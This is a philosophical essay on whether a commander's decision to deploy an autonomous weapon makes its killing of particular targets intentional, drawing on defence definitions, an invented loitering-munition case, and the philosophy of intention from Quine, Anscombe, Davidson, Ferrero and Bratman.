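# Does the Human Decision to Deploy an Autonomous Weapon Make Its Choice of Targets Intentional?

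## What does it mean to call an autonomous weapon's choice of target intentional?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Navies have relied on simple ones to shoot down incoming missiles since the early 1980s, and better sensors and machine learning now make it possible to use them against more kinds of target in more crowded places. When such a weapon kills a soldier, nobody chose that soldier at that moment or approved the strike, but someone, the deployer, did decide to activate the weapon in order to destroy or kill. The deployer is usually a commander or an operator acting on orders. The deployment argument, which some philosophers accept, is that the killing is intentional in the ordinary way because a human intentionally deployed the weapon to kill. On this view, people who object to machines "deciding who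 dies" have misdescribed what happens. To judge the argument, we need to know what a weapon does when it "selects" a target and what makes a death intentional.

### How governments define the weapons

The most quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon that an operator can watch and override still counts as autonomous if it can attack without waiting for the operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take this definition as the model of what they call the standard view.

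The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same words. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites its current wording, which covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". In 2026, a group of government experts agreed a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their definition adds identifying targets to selecting and engaging them, and requires that the weapon can do all three in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that the loss-of-life requirement narrows the definition much, since debris from a missile interceptor can also kill people on the ground.

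None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. Under them, a weapon is autonomous if no human acts between its activation and its attack. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard view therefore covers anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, though the American directive exempts mines from its own rules. They consider this breadth a defect, but it is a useful warning for a question about intention, because anything puzzling about the deaths a sophisticated drone causes may be just as puzzling when a landmine causes them.

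Semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support software fall outside the definition. The American directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. A typical example is a missile that homes in on a tank after a soldier has picked it out. Decision-support software recommends targets to people but applies no force itself. Both raise their own moral questions, but in both cases a person can still identify the specific target before it is attacked.

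The American wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive, and a week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, worried that the revision would be rushed. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum allowed 90 days, which puts the deadline in early September; annual reviews are to follow. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) had recorded no update since January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the new version as pending in July, and Lundgren and Wood, in a draft of 3 November, still quote the 2023 text as the American position. A revision may have appeared that the literature does not yet reflect; if not, the 2023 definition still applies.

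### How a weapon matches the world to a target profile

Richard Moyes, writing in 2019 for the British organisation Article 36, sorts weapons by what their users have to specify. With an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, a commander specifies where and when force will land, based on a judgment that the target is there. With an autonomous weapon, the commander specifies what kind of thing to strike, and the weapon's sensors determine the place and time within some limits of area and duration.

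A target profile specifies what the weapon will strike, as a set of sensed conditions under which it will apply force. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, and a mechanism or computer compares the data with the profile. The weapon strikes if they match and any other conditions hold, such as being inside the permitted area. A profile can be very crude. In a typical anti-personnel mine, it is a spring that gives way under more than about 10 kilograms, and in an anti-vehicle mine the threshold is nearer 150. Some torpedoes use an acoustic signature, some anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source, and some missile defences use a radar signature.

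Sari describes a widespread working assumption that operators fix the target profile in advance and that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. Moyes thinks a future system could conceivably construct profiles for itself, and Article 36 wants a legal ban on weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force. The deployment argument also depends on the assumption that operators fix the profile, since a deployer can hardly intend attacks on a category of targets that the weapon created after launch.

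Even a profile that people write themselves may not match the targets they have in mind. Someone who lays an anti-personnel mine means to hit soldiers, but the mine's profile covers anything heavy enough to press the spring, including children and livestock. Moyes describes a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine, although its commander means to attack armoured vehicles. On a road shared with civilian traffic, that weapon could kill civilians. Designers can narrow the profile, but a very narrow one will miss real targets whose sensor readings are slightly off. However good the match, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when or where, as the Anews explainer *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes.

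The phrase "the weapon's choice of target" is therefore ambiguous. Sari asks whether selecting a target covers both the operator's selection of a category and the system's discovery of a member of it, or only the discovery. If it covers both, humans do part of the selecting even when the weapon is fully autonomous. If it covers only the discovery, the machine does all the selecting, but only because the definition leaves out what the humans contributed. Neither reading implies that the machine has a mind. "Choice" can refer to the point at which one of several suitable candidates becomes the target, and the question is then whether any person's intention extends to that particular target.

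### Intention, intentional action and side effects

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, either as an end or as a means to an end. A woman who intends to catch the 7.40 train tomorrow has decided to catch it, so she sets an alarm and turns down an invitation that would keep her out late. She may also wish for sunshine, but that is only a wish, because she does nothing about it. She intends to catch the train even though it is only a means of getting to work.

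An action is intentional, roughly, if it carries out an intention in more or less the way the agent planned. Someone who presses a switch to light a room turns on the light intentionally, but someone who knocks the switch with an elbow while carrying shopping does not. The match between plan and action is only approximate because plans leave most details open. The person who pressed the switch had no plan about which finger to use or exactly when to press. With autonomous weapons, one of the open details is who is killed, and it is not obvious how many such details count as intentional just because the plan was.

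A foreseen side effect is a result that the agent expects but seeks neither as an end nor as a means. A man who mows his lawn at eight on a Sunday morning knows that he will wake his neighbour, but waking her is not his goal and does not help him cut the grass. One rough test is whether the agent's plan would still succeed if the result did not occur. The man's plan would, because he could cut the grass even if his neighbour slept through the noise. He may still be to blame for waking her, since calling the result a side effect does not settle whether he should have mowed later.

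### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A commander wants to destroy an enemy's self-propelled howitzers, which are heavy guns on armoured vehicles. She sends six loitering munitions over the area where she believes the guns are. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles until its sensors detect something that fits its target profile, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy and Harop, which Sari lists among existing systems, are examples. Here, the profile describes a self-propelled howitzer by its shape and heat. The munitions may search for two hours, and nobody will confirm the individual strikes. The area holds 1,024 vehicles, of which 32 are howitzers.

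Four of the munitions each destroy a howitzer and kill its crew, and one of the explosions also kills a passer-by. A fifth munition hits a lorry that its software has misidentified as a howitzer, and the driver dies. The sixth finds no target. When the two hours are up, 28 howitzers remain. When the commander gave the order, she did not know which guns the munitions would hit or who would be in them, and she did not know that the passer-by or the lorry driver existed.

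Take the crew of one of the four destroyed howitzers, and in particular its gunner. Someone who says that his killing was intentional might be making any of these claims:

- Someone intended that an adversary die.
- This person's death was intentional.
- The choice of this person, rather than another, was intentional.

When a sniper watches two officers through a scope, decides on the taller one and shoots him, all of these claims are true, which is probably why people don't usually separate them in ordinary speech. In the gunner's case, only some of them are still true after the gunner dies.

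That someone intended an adversary's death seems easiest to grant, since the commander sent explosives after guns with people in them, but even this is open to doubt. Her order was to destroy howitzers. If she was counting on the loss of trained crews, their deaths were part of her means. If she only wanted the guns wrecked, and would have been just as satisfied to find that the crews had left them, the deaths begin to resemble the neighbour's waking. It is hard to say whether killing the people inside a vehicle can ever be a mere side effect of blowing it up, so it helps to set that question aside at first and suppose that she did mean the crews to die.

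Even if so, it takes a further step to say that this gunner's death was intentional. The commander had no thought about him. He died because he fit a description she had approved, that of someone crewing a howitzer in that area during those two hours, and he died by the means she had arranged. The deployment argument has to show that if she intended to kill some howitzer crew or other, she killed this man intentionally. Many people will find that step natural, but it needs a defence.

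Whether anyone intentionally chose this gunner over another is a separate question. The commander had decided that howitzers would be targets and that lorries and tanks would not, which on paper reduced 1,024 vehicles to 32. Software, sensors and the positions of the vehicles reduced the 32 to the four whose crews died. Perhaps a munition's search path happened to cross this gunner's position first, or the next howitzer was under trees. So it is consistent to hold that the gunner's death was intentional and that nobody intentionally chose him over the crew 200 metres away. An artillery officer who shells a trench does not choose among the men in it either, but does at least choose the trench and the time.

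### Why the answer matters

The question matters partly because of blame. Most people judge an intended killing differently from an accident or an expected side effect, and whoever intended a death is the obvious person to answer for it. If nobody intended it, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame but for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Anews reports that the UN human rights office raised worries about accountability before the weapons convention's review conference in November 2026. The question also matters legally. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and Sari shows that it becomes unclear when they must do this if a human has chosen only a category of target. New rules may follow, but slowly. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the conference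 gave government experts two more years to draft an instrument without committing anyone to a binding treaty, while the ICRC kept pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target humans.

Some critics complain that machines decide who dies. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official gave the standard reply that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The same report describes revised American targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the invented case, the official's reply is right about the decision to attack howitzers, which the commander made. It is wrong, or at least needs a good deal of argument, about the choice of this gunner over the crews who survived. The commander's order counts against the objection that no human being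 meant the gunner to die, but not, or not yet, against the objection that no human being picked him.

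## How does the argument from the decision to deploy work?

The deployment argument is a reply to critics such as Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group that objects to autonomous weapons because of "their process of making life-and-death determinations". In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016), a philosopher who wants the weapons banned, explains the intuition behind this objection: when such a weapon attacks, it seems that nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and killing a human being without any human intention to do so looks deeply disrespectful. Anyone who accepts the deployment argument will answer that the deployer had that intention when she activated the weapon.

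### The premises

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Designers built the weapon to kill.
2. The deployer knows this.
3. The deployer activates the weapon so that adversaries will die.
4. Whatever a tool does as its user intended, the user does intentionally.
5. So when the weapon kills an adversary, the deployer kills that adversary intentionally.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that several authors make separately. Sparrow, an opponent, probably comes closest to stating it in print. He suggests that it is just as reasonable to see the robot as "a tool by which one person attempts to kill another", although nothing settles in advance who that other person is. On this view, the morally important relationship is between the officer who authorises the launch and the people the officer means to kill. Sparrow compares the officer to someone who fires a cruise missile at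 coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. He doesn't say that someone always intentionally decides that an adversary will die, and he presents the tool view as only one of two ways to see the weapon.

Premises 1 and 2 are less important than they look, and are best taken as evidence for premise 3. Someone who knowingly launches a munition that can only search and destroy will find it hard to deny that she wanted something destroyed. But people can also kill intentionally with things not built for killing, such as cars, and they can activate a lethal weapon without meaning anyone to die. In a dispute about definitions, Lundgren and Wood imagine missile-armed autonomous drones on a purely reconnaissance mission. Suppose one fires because of a fault. Its designers built it to kill and the deployer knew that, but she sent it out to gather information.

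"Built to kill" is also too strong for many of these weapons. Leveringhaus (2013), in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, observes that engineers were designing many of them to destroy objects with a fairly unambiguous signature. His example is Taranis, a stealth aircraft then in development at BAE Systems. He describes it as tracking the signals of radar stations and destroying the stations without an operator's help. Designers build a weapon like that to destroy radars, and the person who deploys it may or may not also want the radar crews dead.

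Common sense supports premise 4, the tool premise. A woman sets a mousetrap before going to bed and finds a dead mouse in the morning. She was asleep when the trap closed and had never seen the mouse, but most people would say she killed it on purpose. Sparrow might reply that the comparison shows what is wrong with autonomous weapons, since he thinks sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. But that is an objection to the morality of the killing, and someone can make it while agreeing that the killing was intentional.

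The tool premise applies only if an autonomous weapon is a tool, and only to what the weapon does *as intended*. Defenders of autonomous weapons have said much more about the first condition than the second.

### Weapons as tools and executors

In a 2013 essay that the Oxford Martin School republished, Leveringhaus thinks it is a mistake to complain that machines choose their targets. He accepts that a robot is an agent in the thin sense that it can sense its surroundings and adjust its behaviour. But it would be a moral agent only if we were justified in praising or blaming it, and he thinks we aren't, because it is a device that humans engineered for particular tasks. He concludes that the proper question is whether humans may use a robot to destroy certain targets, and that it is irrelevant to ask whether robots should be permitted to kill.

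He also appeals to how armies work. Soldiers act under orders, so other people choose their targets. He says the same of robots, which humans will program "to attack particular targets". He thinks a military that let machines decide whom to kill would in effect abolish itself as an institution.

The comparison with soldiers supports premise 3, since it traces the attack to a human decision, but it creates a problem for the tool premise. A soldier with orders to take a hill still picks which defender to shoot, and the killing is his own intentional act, whatever his general intended. If a weapon is related to its commander as a soldier is, we can't simply attribute its actions to her. "Particular targets" is also ambiguous, since it could mean kinds of target or individual ones. The Taranis in his example would need instructions to attack radar stations, but nobody would have to tell it which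 station.

A later paper by Leveringhaus, *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), describes the weapons as executing targeting decisions that their human programmers have made. This is the view closest to premise 4, but it attributes the decision to the programmers, while the deployment argument attributes it to the deployer. In the invented howitzer case, engineers would have decided long before what combination of shape and heat counts as a self-propelled howitzer, while the commander decided where and when to look for one. The same paper condemns the weapons for replacing human agency with artificial agency, so Leveringhaus evidently sees no contradiction in saying that they execute human decisions and that we should resist them.

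An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), states the tool premise more bluntly: "Today, only tools wielded by operators exist". In the past, an operator commanded a weapon with a physical gesture, such as pulling a trigger. Now the operator may do so by switching on a device that selects and engages targets, such as a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a certain area. The entry contrasts such tools with an imaginary machine that has something like moral agency and that it might make sense to hold responsible.

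Lundgren and Wood take a similar view. They don't want to call autonomous weapons agents, because they think agency involves being able to take responsibility for genuine choices. They define an autonomous system in general as one whose processes further a goal, task or mission "set by a human deployer". That wording suits the deployment argument, because it makes a human purpose part of what an autonomous system is. But a definition can't establish how much of what the system then does falls within that purpose. The commander set the mission of destroying howitzers, but whether she thereby intended the death of anyone in particular is a further question.

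Even campaigners against autonomous weapons accept part of this argument. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for a ban on using the weapons against people, but it describes the attack as a human decision that sensors, algorithms and stored target profiles carry out.

Sparrow has doubts about the tool picture. He says that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe that the weapon directly links the killer and the killed. Even a machine without full moral agency might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to cast doubt on the "transmission" of the user's intention. But he concedes that this worry probably relies on a richer idea of autonomy than his paper assumes, and that some weapons being designed for military use seem to have no agency at all. He allows that these arguably do transmit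 the intentions of the people who command their use. This concession would cover many real weapons, and Sparrow makes it even though he wants all autonomous weapons banned.

### Responsibility is easier to show than intention

Much of this literature is about responsibility, which is easier to establish than intention. *Warfare* suggests that the human who decided to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but notes that it can seem unfair to blame that person for a machine's unpredictable actions. Wood (2024), replying to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, holds that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and everything that follows from it. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, adds that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems as "will-extending" ones.

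A landlord who ignores a faulty boiler can be responsible for a tenant's death without having intended it. Similarly, Wood's claim about responsibility could be true of every death an autonomous weapon causes, even if the deployer intended few of them. The idea that a weapon extends someone's will comes closer to supporting the deployment argument, but whether a weapon does so depends on how people use it. For the argument to work, the weapon must have extended the deployer's will in the particular killing being judged.

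### Burri and Kershnar on whether a machine's decision is flawed

Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, defends autonomous weapons differently, arguing that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. She considers four arguments to the contrary and finds none convincing. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, quotes her at length, mostly to complain that she doesn't go far enough. On his account, the arguments she rejects are that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules for a machine, that a machine can't act for the right reasons, that nobody would be responsible for the wrongful harm it did, and that killing by machine is heartless.

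Burri's answer to the argument about rules matters most here. She agrees that applying a moral principle to a situation always takes some interpretation, but argues that the weapon doesn't have to do it. It is enough if "a conscientious human commanding officer" deploys the weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. It needn't be able to replace soldiers in all circumstances or reason about whole missions. The howitzer attack is a fair example of what she has in mind. Sparrow himself accepts that robots may be able to identify legitimate targets very reliably when they are looking for tanks, self-propelled artillery, ships or aircraft in a given area.

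On reasons, she grants that an agent who can reason may show disrespect by killing without the right reasons, but denies that this applies to a machine that can't have reasons. On responsibility, she imagines a programmer who hides the fact that the weapon's software is unpredictable. She says the programmer is reckless and therefore responsible for any unforeseeable harm. Arandjelović replies, fairly, that the programmer could foresee this harm, so the example doesn't cover the harms that worry the critics.

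A defender of the tool premise might use his example of a shooting. If I fire a gun into someone's head, I can't predict exactly which parts of the brain the bullet will damage, but the consequences are foreseeable in the sense that matters. The defender might say that which howitzer the munition will hit is likewise a detail the commander doesn't need to know. But the gunman has already chosen his victim and is unsure only where in that victim the damage will fall, whereas the commander can't predict who her victims will be. Being able to foresee a result is also different from intending it.

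Burri's proposal supports premises 2 and 3, or at least shows what they would look like if deployers behaved well. The officer would know what the weapon can recognise and use it for a purpose that she had thought through. The proposal doesn't depend on the tool premise. Burri's thesis is about targeting decisions that a weapon makes, whereas Leveringhaus would say that humans made those decisions. Burri even suggests that future weapons might have goals and desires of their own and suffer if someone thwarted those desires, which is hard to reconcile with calling the weapons tools. If a machine's decision can be morally acceptable as a machine's decision, Burri's defence can succeed even where no human intended the death.

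Steve Kershnar's chapter "Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problem" appeared in the 2013 collection *Killing by Remote Control*. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard lists it with Burri's chapter as similar to his own view that either the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense or responsibility falls on the people behind it. The thesis in Kershnar's title is broader than the conclusion of the deployment argument, and someone could accept it without accepting the argument's premises. They might believe it because autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and have no opinion about who intends the deaths.

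### Munitions, platforms and planning systems

The plausibility of premises 2 and 3 depends on the kind of weapon the deployer activates. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational planning systems, and finds more cause for concern as the machine does more of the work.

Horowitz points out that a person still chooses to launch a munition, presumably on sufficient information. He therefore sees no significant ethical difference between an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous one and arguably even a bullet. The Harpy, for example, will destroy a radar of the right type whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school, so the person who launches the weapon has to make sure there is a lawful radar for it to find. That person knows what the weapon will attack and wants it attacked.

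A platform is a ship, plane or other system that selects targets and fires munitions at them. Horowitz knew of almost none in use in 2016, except arguably the close-in guns that protect ships and bases. He asks readers to imagine a Reaper drone with software that lets it fly around the world after activation, looking for particular people or groups and firing missiles at them. He says that with platforms, the system begins calculating whether to use force, and the person who launches one may not understand well enough what it will do. That person may still want adversaries to die, but premise 2 is less certain.

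An operational planning system would replace military leaders and their staff. It would estimate the chances of winning, plan the operation, and direct people or robots to carry out the attacks. As far as Horowitz could tell in 2016, nobody had one, even in research. Suppose a defence minister has decided on war, activates such a system, and leaves it to direct an army of machines. She certainly intends adversaries to die. But if the system and its machines are all her tools, the deployment argument implies that she intentionally kills every enemy soldier they kill as planned, even in battles she has never heard of. Perhaps she does, but this case is very different from the mousetrap. Horowitz also mentions a version that would decide *whether* to fight. A minister who activated that one might not yet intend anyone's death, in which case premise 3 would be false.

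Horowitz reports that one side of the accountability debate sees part of the problem as "imagining LAWS as agents, rather than tools", where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems. On this view, an operator who fires an autonomous munition or activates a platform must still ensure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave acceptably. This is a sensible account of operators' duties, but it doesn't establish that they intend each death. Horowitz himself sees a real risk that commanders who use planning systems would stop feeling responsible for the casualties. His essay strongly supports premise 3 for munitions but leaves the tool premise largely undefended.

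### The argument applied to the howitzers

The howitzer case should favour the deployment argument, because the commander's six loitering munitions belong to Horowitz's simplest category. Suppose again that she meant the crews to die.

The claim that someone intended an adversary's death then follows from premise 3 alone, whether or not the munitions are tools. It was true before any munition struck, and it would have stayed true if all six had searched for two hours and found nothing. If critics mean that no human being intended anyone to die, this claim is enough to answer them.

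The argument needs more than the tool premise to show that the gunner's death was intentional. The munition destroyed a howitzer and killed its crew, as the commander intended, so premise 4 implies that she intentionally killed a howitzer crew. To conclude that she intentionally killed this gunner, the defender has to add something like the principle that if someone plans to kill a member of a group, and a member dies in the way she planned, then that member's death is intentional. The mousetrap case makes this principle attractive, because the woman meant to kill a mouse and nobody would say that she killed *this* mouse by accident. But the principle isn't among the five steps, and it needs separate support.

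The premises don't show that anyone intentionally chose this gunner over the crews who survived. There are 35,960 ways to pick four howitzers out of 32, and the commander would have been equally content with any of them. Whichever guns the munitions found, they would have been doing what she intended. She had no intention about which guns, so premise 4 doesn't apply to that choice. To show that the choice was intentional, a defender would have to say that a user intentionally does *everything* her tool does in carrying out the plan, including settling details she left open. That would mean the woman with the mousetrap intentionally killed the mouse at ten past three in the morning rather than at some other time, which is hard to believe.

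### Which premises need testing

The principle about members of a group needs testing first, because without it a conclusion about an adversary's death doesn't extend to this gunner's death. The principle is true only if a person can intentionally kill someone she has never picked out.

The tool premise is doubtful if the munition's selection counts as a decision separate from the commander's, just as the soldier's choice of whom to shoot is separate from the general's order. The words "as its user intended" also keep the premise from covering some of the deaths. The commander did not intend the munition to hit the lorry, and she did not plan to kill the passer-by. If she wanted only to destroy the guns, the premise may not cover the crews' deaths either.

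Premises 2 and 3 assume that one person both knows what the weapon will do and wants it done. In an army, the engineer may understand the target profile, a planner may have chosen the area, and the operator who activates the weapon may only be following an order. Even one person acting alone may lack the purpose described in premise 3. For example, a soldier who switches on a sentry gun may hope that the sight of it keeps everyone away.

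## Can someone intend to kill a person they have not picked out?

The deployment argument needs the principle about groups to show that the gunner was killed intentionally. According to that principle, anyone who kills a member of a group as planned kills that member intentionally. To test the principle, we need to know what the howitzer commander intended, supposing again that she meant the crews to die. "She intended to kill a howitzer crew" could mean several things.

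### General and particular intentions

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, noticed that "I want a sloop" is ambiguous. The speaker may want a particular sloop, which Quine calls the relational sense, or she may want "mere relief from slooplessness", the notional sense, in which case any sloop will do. A sportsman hunting lions is usually hunting in the notional sense, though he could be after one lion that has escaped from a circus. The same distinction applies to belief, since most of us believe that there are spies but few of us believe of a particular person that he is a spy.

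The difference is easy to see in symbols, where ∃x means "there is some x such that":

- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The same parts appear in both lines, in a different order. Cohen (2008) comments that this looks like a difference in the scope of "there is some x", and not like two senses of the verb "believe". If so, we should expect the same ambiguity with "intend", and Quine himself expected his treatment to carry over to other attitudes. For the commander, the two versions are:

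- General intention: she intends that ∃x (x is a howitzer crew in the area, and x dies)
- Particular intention: ∃x (x is a howitzer crew in the area, and she intends that x dies)

She had the general intention to kill a howitzer crew but no particular intention, because she was not committed to killing any one crew rather than another. A general intention doesn't require a possible victim. If every howitzer had driven away the night before, she would still have intended to kill a howitzer crew when she launched the munitions.

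Some philosophers will object to "intends that x dies". Ferrero, in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, quotes Annette Baier's view that a person's intentions must concern that person's own future actions. Anyone who agrees with Baier can read the phrase as "intends to bring about x's death" without changing the order of the parts.

A defender of the deployment argument might try to derive a particular intention from the commander's general one. The commander certainly intended the first crew that a munition found to die, and exactly one crew fits that description. Suppose it was the gunner's crew. Did the commander then intend, of *them*, that they die? Quine allows this form of inference for belief and calls it exportation: if Ralph believes that the man he saw at the beach is not a spy, we may conclude that he believes this of that man, whoever he is. But exportation cannot apply freely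 to intention, because adding "the first" would then turn any general intention into a particular one. We would have to say that a woman who set a mousetrap intended to kill one specific mouse. Exportation has caused trouble for Quine's theory of belief too, although *Quantifiers and propositional attitudes* (2008), a later paper that borrows his title, argues that critics who think it refutes the theory have conflated two of his distinctions. Whatever the right rule for belief, the commander has not picked out a crew if her description fits them only because a munition happened to reach them first.

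Other descriptions might pick out a particular crew. If the commander had been after the gun that shelled her camp at dawn, she would have had one crew in mind, even without knowing which of the 32 it was. In the case described, she had no such gun in mind.

### Conditional intentions

The target profile suggests another way to describe her intention. Perhaps she intended, of anything that fits the profile, that a munition attack it. With ∀x for "for every x", that becomes:

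- Conditional intention: she intends that ∀x (a munition attacks x IF x fits the profile)

This version is closer to how the weapon works, and it also helps the deployment argument most, because the gunner's howitzer was one of the things that fit.

Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, takes his examples from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, in which Donna Elvira sings that she will tear out the heart of the man who betrayed her if she finds him and he does not return to her. Finding him is an enabling condition, since she can't kill him otherwise. His failure to return is a restrictive condition, because even if she finds him, she doesn't mean to kill him if he comes back. In the commander's case, "if it is a howitzer" is restrictive, because the munitions could dive into lorries just as easily and she doesn't want them to. "If a munition finds it" looks like an enabling condition.

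Ferrero denies that IF is the "if" of elementary logic, on which "if C, then D" is true whenever C is false. On that reading, a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive could carry out her intention by killing him. The commander would also have carried out her intention towards 992 of the 1,024 vehicles in the howitzer area before launching anything, because those 992 were not howitzers. Ferrero holds that an intention becomes moot when its condition can no longer be met, so that the person has neither carried it out nor failed to.

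He also argues that a conditional intention is in full force as soon as someone forms it, because that person must already prepare for the condition being met and avoid plans that would get in the way. The commander had the munitions armed and set the limits of the search before anyone or anything had found a howitzer. Criminal law can treat such intentions as real too. The American federal carjacking statute, which Yaffe (2004) discusses in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea*, applies only if the hijacker intended to kill or seriously injure the driver. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the statute covers a hijacker who intended to do so if the driver refused to hand over the car.

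So the commander may well have had a real intention, before the launch, that applied to whoever was crewing the howitzers. But the formula above can't be quite right, because she had six munitions for 32 guns. Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that a rational person's intentions must fit together into a plan that she could carry out if her beliefs are true. If the commander intended the munitions to attack *everything* that fit the profile, she was planning 32 strikes with six munitions, and each of the 28 howitzers that survived was a failure. She would no doubt have liked to destroy all 32 guns, but she did not intend to, since her actual plan was sensible and she might have been pleased with the result.

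Ferrero suggests several ways to deal with intentions that clash like this, and one is to add a restrictive condition. For the commander, that gives:

- She intends that ∀x (a munition attacks x IF x fits the profile and a munition still in the air finds x)

At most six howitzers can meet this condition, so the plan is consistent again. But the added clause determines which crews die, and it refers to something she didn't know and didn't try to influence.

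*A Conditional Intent to Perform* (Klass, 2009) distinguishes foreground conditions, which a person treats as open questions in her planning, from background conditions, which she takes for granted. Klass imagines Jones, a coffee-shop owner who intends to buy the building next door only if she gets a loan. Getting the loan is a foreground condition. Jones would also drop the plan if a Starbucks opened across the street, but she assumes that one won't, so this is a background condition. For the commander, whether a munition would find any given crew was a foreground condition, and it remained an open question for her until after the crew were dead. She took many other things for granted, such as that the war would not end in the next two hours and that the crews would not surrender.

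Ferrero thinks nearly all intentions have unstated conditions like these, which we can discover by asking what the person would want in hypothetical situations. A target profile can include only a few of them. If the gunner and his crew had been standing next to their howitzer with their hands up, the munition would have struck anyway, and their deaths would have fit the profile but not the commander's intention. So a conditional intention doesn't make every death the weapon causes intentional, even when the weapon works perfectly.

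### "She intentionally killed a howitzer crew"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. If a man sawing a plank doesn't know that it belongs to Smith, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though both descriptions are of the same action. Anscombe's test is to ask the man what his reason is for sawing Smith's plank. If he honestly replies that he wasn't aware he was doing that, he wasn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally.

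If we ask the commander why she killed a howitzer crew, she can answer that she wanted to stop the shelling. So she acted intentionally under the description "killing a howitzer crew", provided that the killing went roughly as planned. Suppose instead that one munition's battery had failed and the munition had fallen onto a howitzer it never detected. A crew would have died, as she intended, but it would be odd to say that she killed them intentionally.

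In "Intentional Action" (1994), Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require that an intentional action match the agent's plan closely enough and that its success not depend too much on luck. A beginner who throws a dart wildly and hits the bullseye hasn't hit it intentionally, even though he was trying to. Luck doesn't stop the commander's killing of a howitzer crew from being intentional. If each of the six munitions independently had a two-thirds chance of destroying a howitzer, four hits would be the average, and the chance that all six would fail would be (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729. She could be almost certain that some howitzer crew would die, and the four crews that were killed died in the way she had planned.

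### "She intentionally killed this crew"

Suppose the gunner's howitzer was beside an orchard. If someone had asked the commander, as the munition dived, "Why are you destroying the gun by the orchard?", she would have said, "I didn't know I was." By Anscombe's test, her action was not intentional under *that* description.

Donald Davidson's essay "Agency" (1971) offers the defender some help. Hamlet stabs through a wall hanging and kills the man behind it, who turns out to be Polonius. Davidson says that Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the hanging but does not intentionally kill Polonius, even though these are the same killing. For Davidson, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. The killing of the gunner's crew is therefore the commander's action, and not merely a result of something she did, because it was intentional under the description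 "killing a howitzer crew". But it doesn't follow that she intentionally killed *them*, just as it doesn't follow that Hamlet intentionally killed Polonius. In a 1963 passage that Di Nucci quotes, Davidson says that an agent acts for a reason only if she favours actions of a certain kind and believes that her action, under the description in question, is of that kind. The commander had no beliefs about the gun by the orchard, so she had no such belief about killing its crew.

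Still, Hamlet made a mistake, since he thought he was stabbing the king, and the commander made no mistake about the gunner. In an example of Anscombe's, a man goes shopping with a list, and if what he buys doesn't match the list, the mistake is in his shopping and not in the list. If the commander's order is the list, destroying a lorry was a mistake of this kind and destroying the gun by the orchard was not. When she learns who died there, she has no reason to say that she got the wrong man. If his family ask why he died, she can say that he was crewing a howitzer, which was her reason for the whole attack. Similarly, if a man bombs a train because he wants to kill passengers, few people would accept that he didn't intentionally kill the woman in the third carriage just because he had never heard of her.

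Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, that you do something intentionally only if you intend to do it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of winning a prize. Through skill, he hits target 1, and it seems that he hits it intentionally. If he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since his attitude to each was the same. But it would be irrational to intend two things that he knew he couldn't both achieve, and his strategy was perfectly rational. So he didn't specifically intend to hit either target, even though he hit target 1 intentionally. If Bratman is right, the commander may have killed this crew intentionally even though she had no particular intention about them.

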